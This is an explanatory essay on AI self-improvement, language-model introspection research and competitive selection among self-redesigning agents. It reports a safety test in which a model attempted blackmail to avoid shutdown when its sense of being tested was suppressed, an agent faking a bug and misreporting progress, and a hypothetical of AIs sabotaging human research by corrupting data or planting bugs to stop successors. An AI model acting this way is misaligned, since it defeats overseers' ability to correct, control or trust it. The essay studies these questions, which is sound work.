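Cunningham and colleagues ask what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without any more human researchers or computing power. Their model has two loops. Better algorithms affect how easily researchers find further ones, usually by making them harder to find. They also make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help with the search. The strength of each link is the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1 per cent. Write a for the effect of existing algorithms on the rate of new improvements, b for the effect of AI capability on that rate, and c for the effect of algorithms on capability.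 Progress accelerates by itself if

a + b × c > 1.

Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8, which gives a total of 0.8. Each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, its growth rate falls by about 13 per cent. If AI became twice as useful in research, so that b was 1, the total would be 1.2, and each doubling would raise the growth rate by about 15 per cent.

To quantify the condition, they measured capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest that the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Research productivity doubles every eight points at 9 per cent and every five points at 15 per cent.

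On these numbers the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, but Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and think the return has been rising. The threshold could also move. They say the loop could be weakened by a shortage of human judgement about which ideas are worth trying, data, or computing power for experiments, among other things. AI might also become very good at tuning algorithms without improving as much at other work. To reduce the uncertainty, they want AI companies to publish direct measures of what models contribute, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces.

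This model has no separate term for self-understanding, so it allows AI systems to accelerate their own progress while understanding little of how they work. But an agent that can't foresee what a change will do has to use computing power to build the changed version and test it. The Darwin Gödel Machine worked even though half its new agents were broken, because each one took little computing power to make. If every trial meant training a large network, the same failure rate would make the method impractical. An AI that could explain its own workings well enough to rule out most bad changes in advance would then have a large advantage, even if its explanations were incomplete.

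## What language models know about themselves

An AI that could explain its own workings would waste fewer trials on bad changes, but each improvement might make those workings harder to explain. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) suggested that as a system becomes more complex, it may need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself. A system that can analyse itself completely at first may therefore lose that ability as it improves. Yampolskiy called this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

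His examples are that a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and that people can read their own DNA but still don't know how it produces their intelligence. These examples show that a mind can be too simple to understand itself, but not that the gap widens with intelligence. People know far more about brains, including their own, than squirrels do.

### When complexity outgrows understanding

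Whether the gap widens depends on two growth rates. As a made-up example, suppose a first-generation AI would need 100 facts to explain itself fully and can work out 10 of them. In one case, the number of facts needed grows tenfold with each generation and the number the AI can work out grows fivefold. In the other, the number needed grows fivefold and the number it can work out grows tenfold.

| Generation | Facts needed (first case) | Facts worked out (first case) | Share understood (first case) | Share understood (second case) |
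|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 250 | 2.5% | 40% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 1,250 | 1.25% | 80% |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 6,250 | 0.6% | 100% |

The share halves each time in the first case and doubles each time in the second until it reaches 100%. Any lasting difference between the rates has the same effect, so the obstacle doesn't depend on Yampolskiy's word "exponentially".

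Even in the first case, the fifth generation knows 625 times as many facts about itself as the first did. That may be enough to find the next improvement. Later generations can also fully understand earlier ones, but only from further and further back. The third generation fully understands the first, two versions back, while the seventeenth fully understands none later than the eleventh, six versions back.

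Yampolskiy also describes a result by Matt Mahoney about programs that improve themselves without outside information. It limits how fast the length of a program's shortest complete description can grow. Anyone who has the first version can recreate the millionth by running each version to produce the next, and the number one million takes only about 20 bits to write down. The shortest description of the millionth version is therefore at most slightly longer than that of the first. But short instructions for producing something don't necessarily explain it. The millionth row of Rule 30 can be produced from short instructions too, yet nobody has a short account of its pattern. Mahoney's result also doesn't cover an AI that learns from new data.

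### Asking a model to predict itself

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, are convenient for studying self-knowledge because researchers can ask them questions. But their training text includes many people's descriptions of their own minds, so a model can give a convincing account of its thinking that has nothing to do with what its network did.

In an early study, *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to predict its own behaviour and a second to predict the first model's behaviour from examples. On new cases, the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggested that it had information about itself that the second lacked.

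Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, were doubtful about introspection in language models. They noted that strong signs of it had appeared only after special training, and that two models may differ in ways unrelated to introspection. They tested for it using grammar. A language model gives every sentence a probability, so researchers can see whether it favours "the keys are here" over "the keys is here" without asking it anything, then ask it directly which sentence is grammatical. Across 21 models, a model's direct answers matched its own probabilities no more closely than its general similarity to other models would explain.

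Zhang and colleagues review many such experiments, including another study by Song and colleagues in which models estimated their own "temperature", the setting that controls how random their output is. The models did this well, but they estimated another model's temperature equally well. Song and colleagues propose that self-knowledge counts as introspection only if the agent gets it more reliably or with less effort than an outside observer could.

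This is a sensible definition of introspection, but an agent doesn't need introspection in this sense to redesign itself. An AI that learned about itself only the way an engineer learns about a machine would still know what to change. Introspection would matter mainly if it took less effort than that kind of study.

### Planting a concept in a network

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. In a four-step experiment reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) altered these numbers directly and then asked the model about the change.

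1. Ask the model to talk about each of 50 random words, record its activations just before it replies, and subtract the average for other words. The result is a pattern for each word.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. Add one word's pattern to the activations at a chosen layer while the model answers.
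4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injection, names the right concept, and reports the injection before using the word.

Without the last condition, a model could read its own repeated mentions of dust and guess that the injected thought was about dust.

Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey also injected the patterns during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found that they did not make it more likely to say yes.

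In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. Very strong injections produced garbled text. Even in successful trials, the model often added details about how the injection felt, and the experiment can't establish whether those details had any basis.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. So the model's account of its intentions depended on its earlier internal state, and an experimenter could make that account false by altering that state.

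These experiments test whether a model can report a single concept. A model would have to report more than that to explain itself, and Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe how they do calculations.

### How little the test requires

Later work suggests that detecting an injection may take little self-knowledge. Hahami and colleagues found that injections could push models towards answering yes, and then designed a test in which a model reads several sentences, researchers disturb its activations during one of them, and the model has to pick out which one. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used this test in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. With nine sentences, a model that guessed would be right 11.1 per cent of the time.

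Rubin and colleagues ran this experiment on OLMo 3, a model with 32 billion weights whose developers publish copies from every stage of training. The injection was four times the size of a typical activation. On the same trials, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to find the disturbed sentence.

| Stage of training | Outside probe | Model's own answer |
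|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens (word pieces) | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the network already contained the answer, but the model couldn't report it. The probe scored 37.2 per cent even on a network with random weights. A large disturbance leaves a trace in almost any network of this kind, so the model only has to learn to detect it. Detecting such a trace is far from explaining how the model reasons. The results also depended on where the disturbance entered, and the released model's score fell to 37.7 per cent when Rubin and colleagues moved it from the first layer to the seventh.

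Other experiments separate abilities that Lindsey's test combined. Lederman and Mahowald found that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) told models that half the trials would contain no injection. Rubin and colleagues report that success in this work depended on the layer, and that yes-or-no detection emerged when the developers trained the model on preferences between answers. This fits Lindsey's finding that models without such later training raised so many false alarms that they showed no net ability. However, OLMo learned to locate a disturbance before preference training.

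### Larger and newer models

Lindsey tested directly whether introspection rises with capability by comparing nine Claude models. The two most capable, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, did best, but there was no strong relationship between capability and introspection among the other seven. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to refuse fewer requests did better than the public versions of the same models, though several of them also raised many false alarms. So part of the difference between models comes from how willing they are to answer, which depends on training as well as capability.

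The review by Zhang and colleagues includes more encouraging results. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were better at judging whether their own answers were right. Vaugrante and colleagues found in 2026 that models trained to behave harmfully could report how harmful they had become, and larger models did so more accurately. Betley and colleagues similarly found that models trained to write insecure code could state that their code was insecure.

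Laine and colleagues found in 2024 that the best models of the time were much worse than people at recognising their own outputs. Steyvers and Peters concluded that models' confidence in their answers is often accurate but comes from surface patterns in language.

An agent that knows how often it makes mistakes, or that its code tends to be insecure, knows what to work on when it redesigns itself. But the experiments measure only one side of the race that Yampolskiy described, because they don't measure how much there is to explain. A model ten times larger could do better on every one of these tests while understanding a smaller share of its own network.

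### Reading a network from outside

An AI could also study models like itself with interpretability tools. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) compares several of these tools.

- A linear probe is cheap, but researchers must choose the concept in advance, and the probe may find information that the model never uses.
- Sparse dictionary learning splits activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Someone then has to work out what each feature means. Language models can do this by reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writing a description, which is the best-known form of automated interpretability.
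- Attribution graphs trace which features led to one particular output.
- Some methods produce descriptions in ordinary sentences. Researchers can insert an activation into a prompt and ask the model to describe it, or train a second model to answer questions about activations. They can also train one network to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

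The last method has a built-in check, because a description that omits too much gives a poor reconstruction. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that free-text methods take much more computation and may describe things that aren't in the activations. Even an accurate description of an activation doesn't explain why the network produced it.

Gurnee and colleagues developed a tool that takes less compute, the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to use that word, immediately or later in the text. They estimate this effect by averaging across a thousand texts, so the pattern doesn't depend much on any one context. The J-space is the set of states that combine a small number of these patterns.

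### The part a model can report

To see whether the J-space affects what a model reports, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern, the model answered "rugby".

They then split the activity for each concept into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part made up 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. Swapping that part alone moved the new concept into the model's top five answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size. The 5 per cent fell to zero when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

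The model's answers in these tests came from a small part of its activity, the J-space, which never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations. Typically, about 25 patterns were active in it at once. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at a time.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, gives an example of how this limits a model's knowledge of itself. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude answered "French" when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The part of the network that wrote the text didn't rely on the part that supplied the reports. A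 model in this state would describe its own writing incorrectly even if it answered honestly.

Neither the 10 per cent nor the probe's 99.1 per cent measures how much of a model's behaviour anyone can explain. A small part of the activity can matter a great deal. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, the model still answered multiple-choice questions and judged the mood of a text about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions that needed two silent steps of reasoning fell almost to zero under the heaviest suppression. It did better on arithmetic problems when it could write out the steps.

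The lens can also reveal reasons that a model leaves out of its answers. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive planned to shut it down and had been having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but "fake" and "fictional" were active in its J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed those patterns and others with similar meanings, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still refused on ethical grounds in most runs, so its suspicion that the test was artificial explained only part of its good behaviour.

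There is some evidence that more capable models have more control over the J-space. When researchers told models to concentrate on a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the J-space more often in larger models. This doesn't mean that larger models can report a larger share of what they do.

The lens has gaps. Each pattern corresponds to one word or word fragment, so an idea such as "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. The researchers can't interpret some readings, and they don't know whether the first third of the network has no J-space content or whether the lens fails to find it.

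### Changing a model with a partial explanation

An incomplete account of how a model works can still guide a redesign. Gurnee and colleagues thought that models reason silently with patterns for things they might say. If so, training a model on what it would say if interrupted should change how it reasons without interruption.

Researchers took tasks that an AI agent had half finished, added a request to pause and reflect, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer with thoughts about honesty and other principles. They then tested the model on ordinary tasks without that request. In one test, an agent had faked a software bug and had to report its progress. The average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

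The patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honest" had become more active in the J-space. Suppressing them raised the score to 0.22, close to its starting value, while suppressing them in the original model made no difference. The prediction was less accurate on a test in which the model was instructed to deceive users. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, but suppression raised it only to 0.23, so training must have caused some of the change in another way.

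This is better evidence than the injection experiments for the value of self-explanation, because the researchers used a partial theory of the network to choose a change and predict its effect. People did this work, but an AI with the same tools could in principle do it on a copy of itself.

### Quasi-introspection

Zhang and colleagues summarize the evidence as "quasi-introspection". They look for four abilities and judge each to be limited in current models.

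| Ability | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Modelling its own abilities | Partial |
| Simulating itself to predict its behaviour | Weak |
| Finding its own errors | Unreliable |
| Using self-knowledge to change itself | Shallow, and soon stops producing gains |

The paper describes models' self-knowledge as fragmentary and approximate, which is fair. Opus 4.1 missed about 80 per cent of injections under the best conditions, and models that revise their own answers without outside feedback often make them worse. In one study that Zhang and colleagues cite, models trained to detect injections still could not resist them.

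They also say that this self-knowledge lacks the causal grounding their definition requires, which is that a report must depend on the state it describes. That claim is too strong for the narrow cases above. Lindsey changed a model's state and its report changed to match, and Gurnee and colleagues did the same with "soccer" and "rugby". The argument about completeness is stronger, but its formal standard requires a system to have a complete description of itself that it can simulate, which is more than most redesigns need.

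### Which limits would last

Zhang and colleagues suggest three reasons for the shortfall in current models. All of them look at least partly fixable.

One argument is that a deployed model can't read its own weights because they take up far more space than the text it can consider at once. The argument also holds that because weights are numerical, any self-description would be approximate and its errors would build up. This second claim is doubtful, since a computer stores each weight as a fixed string of bits, which a program can read and copy exactly. A model with access to the file could also write programs to analyse it piece by piece, much as a biologist studies a genome without memorising it. Whether a model can study its own weights therefore depends mostly on its permissions and tools.

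Another limit is that standard models pass each token through a fixed number of layers, which is too few steps for a model to simulate itself in one pass. Writing out intermediate steps allows more computation, but Zhang and colleagues object that this computation operates on the text, not on the network itself. Running a copy of the network would meet this objection, but any agent would still need time to run the copy.

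Their third reason is that models learn to talk about themselves from human writing. Developers could change this by training models on questions with known answers. Rubin and colleagues mention two experiments that suggest this could work. In one, training made models better at locating disturbances. In the other, training on deliberate changes to activations made models rely less on signals that merely accompany the state they report.

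Any agent would probably be limited in what it could report about itself as it runs, because Breuer's theorem about observers implies that a machine can't in general keep a full record of its own present state. Some selection like that of the J-space is therefore unavoidable, though the theorem doesn't fix the reportable share at 10 per cent. An agent can avoid much of the problem by recording its activity on outside storage and studying it later, as long as the study is worth the time.

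The Munchausen obstacle would be an economic limit of this kind, and the agent's own choices partly determine the growth rates behind it. An agent could accept a less capable design that is easier to analyse, or train itself to do more of its reasoning in a form it can report. Researchers could find out whether models' understanding of themselves is keeping up with their complexity by having each generation try to explain itself and the one before it, then testing how well the explanations predict the effects of changes to the models.

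The J-space experiments also suggest that an agent would be slowest to find its habitual traits by introspection. Gurnee and colleagues found that automatic processing mostly bypasses the J-space, and they warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might do the same. An agent could likewise fail to report a love of gossip that had become a habit, though an outside probe might still find it.

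## Competing agents that redesign themselves, and how much slack remains

A habit that an agent can't report may still disappear if rivals without it do better. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways competition between advanced minds could eliminate everything people value, even as those minds became more intelligent.

One scenario starts with uploads, which are human minds copied into software, like Hanson's ems. Engineers learn to separate a mind's abilities into modules that can be plugged into other minds. An upload then has little reason to do its own arithmetic when it can rent a better arithmetic module, and eventually the same is true of language and of decisions about its own life. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves lose ground to the ones that rent. The result could be a rich and very capable economy in which nobody is conscious. This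 might not happen, because a mathematics module may work well only with a language module made to fit it, and then minds with a roughly human structure could remain the most efficient. Bostrom argues that nobody has a good reason to be confident that they would.

In the other scenario the workers stay conscious, but humour, friendship, art and play no longer help them compete, so the surviving agents do dull work without a break.

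People today are a long way from either outcome. Most have far fewer children than they could support, and the economy has long grown faster than the population, which leaves room for activities that do nothing for survival. Bostrom thinks software that copies itself could quickly end this slack. Suppose the economy doubles every year and the number of uploads doubles every week. After ten weeks there are 1,024 times as many uploads, but the economy is only about 14 per cent larger, so average income has fallen to roughly a nine-hundredth of what it was. As in Hanson's economy of ems, incomes would stop falling near the cost of running an upload, which would leave uploads unable to afford any waste.

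### From understanding to trimming

Neither scenario mentions self-understanding. The worry that full self-understanding would end selection slack depends on five steps.

1. An agent with full self-explanation can list its traits and work out how much each one slows its growth.
2. It can remove any trait without damaging the rest.
3. Its rivals can do this too, and at least one of them does.
4. The trimmed rival grows faster and gains resources at the expense of agents that kept the trait.
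5. Those agents must trim themselves as well, or they dwindle.

An agent that understands itself can remove parts of itself, but the motive has to come from competition. An agent that values friendship has no wish to delete that value until keeping it becomes dangerous. Bostrom notes that agents that foresee losing may give up what they value before any rival overtakes them.

If self-understanding must stay partial, steps 1 and 2 fail for some valued traits, though not all, and those traits survive. A peacock's tail is a burden, but it shows peahens that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and people's wit and music may partly serve the same purpose. Such display is useful only while others have no easier way to judge quality. Bostrom expects advanced agents to replace much of it with auditors who inspect minds directly. If minds are too opaque to audit, display may remain useful. Not all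 of it is worth keeping, though. Bostrom's examples include the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, whose chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

For a trait that is simply a burden, the corollary fails.

### A trait that costs 1 per cent

In a hypothetical example, two kinds of agent start out equally numerous and differ only in that the first loves gossip, which reduces its growth by 1 per cent per generation. All the agents copy themselves perfectly, and none can detect an effect smaller than 2 per cent, so the gossiping agents never discover a reason to change.

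| Generation | Gossips for each non-gossip | Gossips as a share of all agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.004% |

The last row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times. If the world has room for two million agents, about 86 gossips remain. Nobody removed the trait or knew how much it slowed growth. Agents can't deliberately remove a trait if they don't know it is harmful, but selection works through growth, whether or not anyone measures it.

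Slate Star Codex gives a grimmer example that also uses a 1 per cent difference. On an imaginary planet, a solar flare occasionally kills every animal that lacks a magnetic shield, and a shield raises an animal's food needs by 1 per cent. In the long gaps between flares, unshielded animals replace the shielded ones. Each flare then kills all but the few mutants that happen to have shields, and the cycle starts again. If a 1 per cent difference can eliminate even a trait that the species needs to survive, a love of gossip is unlikely to last.

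The gossips in the table could lose share without dying out. If there is plenty of empty space, the other agents might double in each generation while the gossips multiply by 1.98, and both populations would become enormous. Bostrom distinguishes this kind of defeat from extinction but still counts it as a disaster, because the faster growers take space and matter that the others would have put to better use. He also doubts that the slower growers could defend what they had forever.

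The illustration relies on two assumptions that may be false. One is that some agents lack the trait. If every agent had it and no change ever removed it, selection could not act on it. This could happen if the trait were inseparable from something useful. But agents that only partly understand themselves tend to produce variants without the trait, because agents that improve themselves by trial and error often break things they weren't trying to change, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

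The other assumption is that the trait's disadvantage stays at 1 per cent however rare it becomes. Millidge points out that plankton compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean, but no single kind has taken over. One reason is that when a species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which helps the rarer ones. Rarity may help some valued traits in the same way. For example, the last agent that still enjoyed gossip might gain an advantage from being the only one who knew what the others were doing.

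### What stops selection

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich examine AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's claim that natural selection will make advanced AI selfish. They start from biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, the differences must affect survival and reproduction, and offspring must resemble their parents. They add that real cases meet these conditions to different degrees, so the question for AI is how strong selection would be. There are several ways to weaken selection.

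Near-perfect copying could limit evolution, which needs faithful copies but also occasional errors that produce new variants. Cells make roughly one error or fewer for every ten billion letters of DNA they copy, and software can be even more accurate. Bostrom suggests that uploads could check each copy against the original several times before running it, and that designers could encrypt a machine's control system so that any random change would almost certainly destroy the machine.

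This prevents new variants but does not remove existing ones. In the illustration above, all copying was perfect and the gossips still lost. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that some people alive today would copy themselves as often as possible if they were uploaded, and would give up leisure to do it. Perfect copying would preserve their preferences too. Agents that redesign themselves also change on purpose, and Bostrom warns that new abilities may affect character in ways nobody can fully predict. Banning all such changes would work, but he thinks a society frozen in that way would be undesirable in itself.

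Selection removes little slack in a few generations. After ten generations, a trait that lowers fitness by 1 per cent has hardly declined. A thousand generations take a millennium if agents reproduce once a year, and less than three years if they reproduce daily. Agents that never die and can't lose their property might not need to reproduce at all, but agents that do reproduce would still beat them to resources that nobody owns yet.

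*Small populations.* Luck matters more when there are few competitors, and Slate Star Codex mentions islands and mountain valleys where a gene can take over by chance. By a standard formula from population genetics, if half of a population of ten are gossips with a 1 per cent disadvantage, the chance that gossips eventually take over is about 47 per cent. In a population of 1,000, also half gossips, it is about one in 22,000. So if only a handful of AI systems ever compete, a small disadvantage may make little difference to which of them win. But chance doesn't favour valued traits either. The ten agents lose their love of gossip slightly more often than they keep it, and if ten valued traits each faced the same odds independently, all ten would survive about once in 1,700 times.

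Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with the breeding of domestic animals. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and can choose the docile ones, so intense selection doesn't have to favour selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision, would be a grave danger.

They also argue that selection weakens when designers plan large changes and borrow ideas from competitors, because success then no longer depends on ancestry. This helps some traits more than others. Gossips slowed by a bad search routine can copy a better one from their rivals and go on gossiping, but if the gossip itself takes up the time, borrowing won't help. Borrowing can also make it harder for such traits to survive, because a profitable change can spread to every agent in a day, before the agents that started it have multiplied.

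A group can agree on rules that give its members slack, if it punishes those who break them. Slate Star Codex gives the example of universities that grant tenure. A researcher facing an annual review has to publish quick, forgettable papers, while one with a permanent job can spend years on something difficult. If difficult work makes a university famous, universities that protect their researchers from competition have an advantage over those that don't.

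Badly chosen rules can backfire. In an experiment that Slate Star Codex describes, scientists divided insects into groups and killed off any group that grew too large, hoping to breed insects that had smaller families. Instead, they bred insects that ate one another's young, because the rule targeted group size and so favored insects that kept the group small at the expense of others' offspring.

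Rules also have to cover every significant competitor, because a country that protected leisure would fall behind countries that didn't, and selection would continue between countries. Bostrom concludes that if competition leads to a terrible outcome by default, only a "singleton" could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, which might be a democratic world government, an alliance, one very powerful machine, or even a self-enforcing moral code. It could tax efficient minds rather than ban them, and subsidise the kinds of mind worth having. In the illustration, a subsidy that raised the gossips' growth by slightly more than 1 per cent would save them. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could become oppressive and permanent.

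Agreements of this kind require more understanding of minds. Whoever pays the subsidy has to know which agents qualify, and an agent that has deleted the protected trait has a strong incentive to hide the deletion. It would be fairly easy to check whether an agent still gossips, but nobody yet has an agreed test for consciousness, which matters far more.

### How self-understanding could protect values

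An agent that understands itself well could rebuild everything except its goals, including its memory, planning and hardware, and check that the new version still has those goals. Without that understanding, it would risk changing its goals with each redesign.

Such an agent could also copy a rival's methods without adopting the rival's aims. Suppose a rival grows faster because it never takes time off. The first agent can work just as hard during the contest and enjoy its leisure afterwards, so its love of leisure doesn't put it at a disadvantage. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called the general idea the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can do whatever their competitors do.

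The assumption that an agent can put off acting on its values until it has won fails for some values. An agent that refuses to lie can't postpone being honest, and one that wants its workers to be conscious can't use unconscious ones in the meantime. A competitor that wants growth for its own sake is also a problem. Imagine two settlers racing to claim land, one of whom wants to end up living in a forest. The other can burn every tree for fuel and reach the next valley sooner. The first settler can copy him only by destroying the forests he wanted, and he can't make a deal to spare them with someone who cares only about the next valley.

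Checking successors also takes resources, and an agent that will accept any successor, whatever its goals, can skip the check. If checking slows growth by 1 per cent per generation, the careful lineage falls behind exactly as the gossips did. If better self-understanding reduces that to 0.01 per cent, the careful lineage keeps about 90 per cent of its relative size after 1,000 generations. Self-understanding would then favour agents with stable values, because they could preserve those values with little loss of growth.

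Bostrom suggests that an upload about to change itself could first make a copy and give the copy the power to reverse the change within a set period if the copy disapproves. This precaution doesn't require much understanding, because the copy shares the original's values and can notice that the new version has become cruel without knowing how it works. The copy might still miss a change that shows only in rare situations.

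### Agents that hold back

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, law professor Salib (2024) doubts that a capable AI unable to secure its successors' goals would improve itself as soon as it could, because a more capable system with different goals threatens an AI in the same way that it threatens people.

An AI could train its successor on the same scoring rule that its own makers used, but the successor might still have different values, because a trained system may not value what its score measures. Salib describes an AI that was rewarded for making paper clips and learned to value bending metal, since bending always earned the reward. It trains a stronger successor with the same rule. The successor finds that casting clips in moulds is faster, and learns to value casting. The successor scores higher, but the first AI would regard it as a powerful rival that wastes metal.

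Something similar happened in an experiment that Salib cites. Researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a setting where keys were scarce, then moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests. It collected every key before opening the last chest, because it had learned to value keys and not only the chests they opened.

An AI can't simply copy its learned goals into its successor, because they are spread over billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. Exact copies of the whole system avoid that problem but may compete with each other. If the AI cares about the metal that *it* bends, for example, each copy cares about its own metal. Salib thinks faster hardware would be one of the safer upgrades.

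He then expects an AI to become able first to see the danger, then to improve itself, and last to secure its successor's goals, because each ability looks harder than the one before. Most people can understand why a misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous, few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has worked out how to guarantee those systems' goals. So an AI of about human ability would see the danger and decline to improve itself until it could secure its successor's goals.

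The risk of losing its values in a redesign would be a much better reason for an agent's slack to survive than ignorance, because the agent can avoid that risk by no longer redesigning itself. But it will stop for this reason only if it knows how little it understands and cares what its successors value. An agent that doesn't care, or that only wants as many successors as possible, has no such reason to stop and will continue redesigning itself.

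The cautious agents would therefore need an agreement. Salib suggests that AIs could manage this better than people can, because there may be only a few of them at first and they might show one another their code. He acknowledges that sharing code helps only if the relevant parts can be interpreted, which may be hard. Agents too opaque to trust their own successors may also be unable to reassure each other. They might do better to watch for large training runs, which use a lot of computing power and are easier to detect than intentions.

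People could also keep improving AI even if the AIs didn't want them to. Salib imagines the AIs sabotaging this research by corrupting data or planting bugs. The AI systems that already help with AI research don't test his prediction, because they mostly do work that people assign. The restraint he describes is temporary, because an agent loses its reason to wait once it can secure its successors' goals.

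### Trading away goals

An agent that could read and edit its own goals would normally have no reason to change them. An AI that wants paper clips, for example, would reject a switch to wanting drawing pins because it would lead to fewer paper clips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that the presence of other agents can give an agent a reason to change its goals.

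In their story, an AI that wants only paper clips realises that its programmers may switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would have no reason to believe that it would keep its word once it was safe. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paper clips and to the programmers' wishes, and makes the change visible. In a made-up example, an unchanged AI might have a 10 per cent chance of surviving to make a million clips, which is 100,000 on average. If the new goals guarantee its survival and it uses half its resources for clips, it makes 500,000, so changing its goals produces more clips than keeping them.

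How much of its original purpose an agent gives up depends on the competition. An AI much stronger than everyone else need not please anyone, while one with a few serious rivals would make some concessions. In a crowded contest where any small disadvantage is fatal, Miller and colleagues expect each agent to keep giving up a little more of its original purpose to gain others' trust, until nearly all agents have much the same goals and only a few per cent of the original purpose remains. For example, giving up 3 per cent of what is left at each of 100 steps would leave less than 5 per cent.

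This is a stronger form of the argument that self-redesign ends slack, because the agents give up their purposes as well as their pastimes. It is also a thought experiment, and its outcome depends on whom the agent has to please. Early in the story, the AI has to please people and comes to care about them, which is little or no loss from a human point of view.

Opacity does protect an agent's goals in this case, because changing them to win trust works only if others can see the change, at least in part. Agents whose goals nobody can read have no reason to change them for this purpose, though they may end up in more fights because nobody can believe their promises.

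### Values as shortcuts, slack as drift

Millidge gives a further reason why better understanding might leave agents with fewer values. He argues that people hold to rules such as not stealing partly because they can't work out every case. Theft usually provokes retaliation, and a general rule against it lets people apply that experience with almost no effort. An agent that could calculate exactly when a theft would go unpunished wouldn't need the rule. It might cooperate nearly all the time, but only because it kept calculating that cooperation was the better choice.

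If some processes can't be shortened, agents may never reach that point. Competitors' actions are usually the hardest part of a competition to predict, and they become harder to predict as the competitors become smarter. Rules of thumb could then stay useful at any level of intelligence.

That would save the rules, but perhaps not what people care about in them. A commenter on the talk objects that people drop a rule they keep only to save effort as soon as it stops being useful, as they might switch to a better appointment calendar. Caring about a friend for the friend's own sake can last even when it no longer benefits them. Humans also find it hard to stop caring, whereas an agent that can redesign itself could delete that care. An agent that really cared about its friend wouldn't want to, just as a parent wouldn't take a pill to stop loving a child, but it might do so if competition left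 it no other way to survive.

Millidge is also sceptical that slack is good for values. A trait that nothing selects for tends to drift, and most changes to something that works make it worse. This fits his view that human values came from harsh selection, which favoured groups that cooperated over individuals who didn't. The same commenter agrees that slack doesn't reliably produce goodness, but adds that competition doesn't either.

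Drift can remove a trait even without rivals, since a small chance of deleting it by accident adds up over many redesigns. Slack lets an agent keep the trait without losing to rivals, but the agent still has to notice when the trait is gone. An agent with a reliable test for the trait could check each new version before switching to it, and keep the old one if the test failed.
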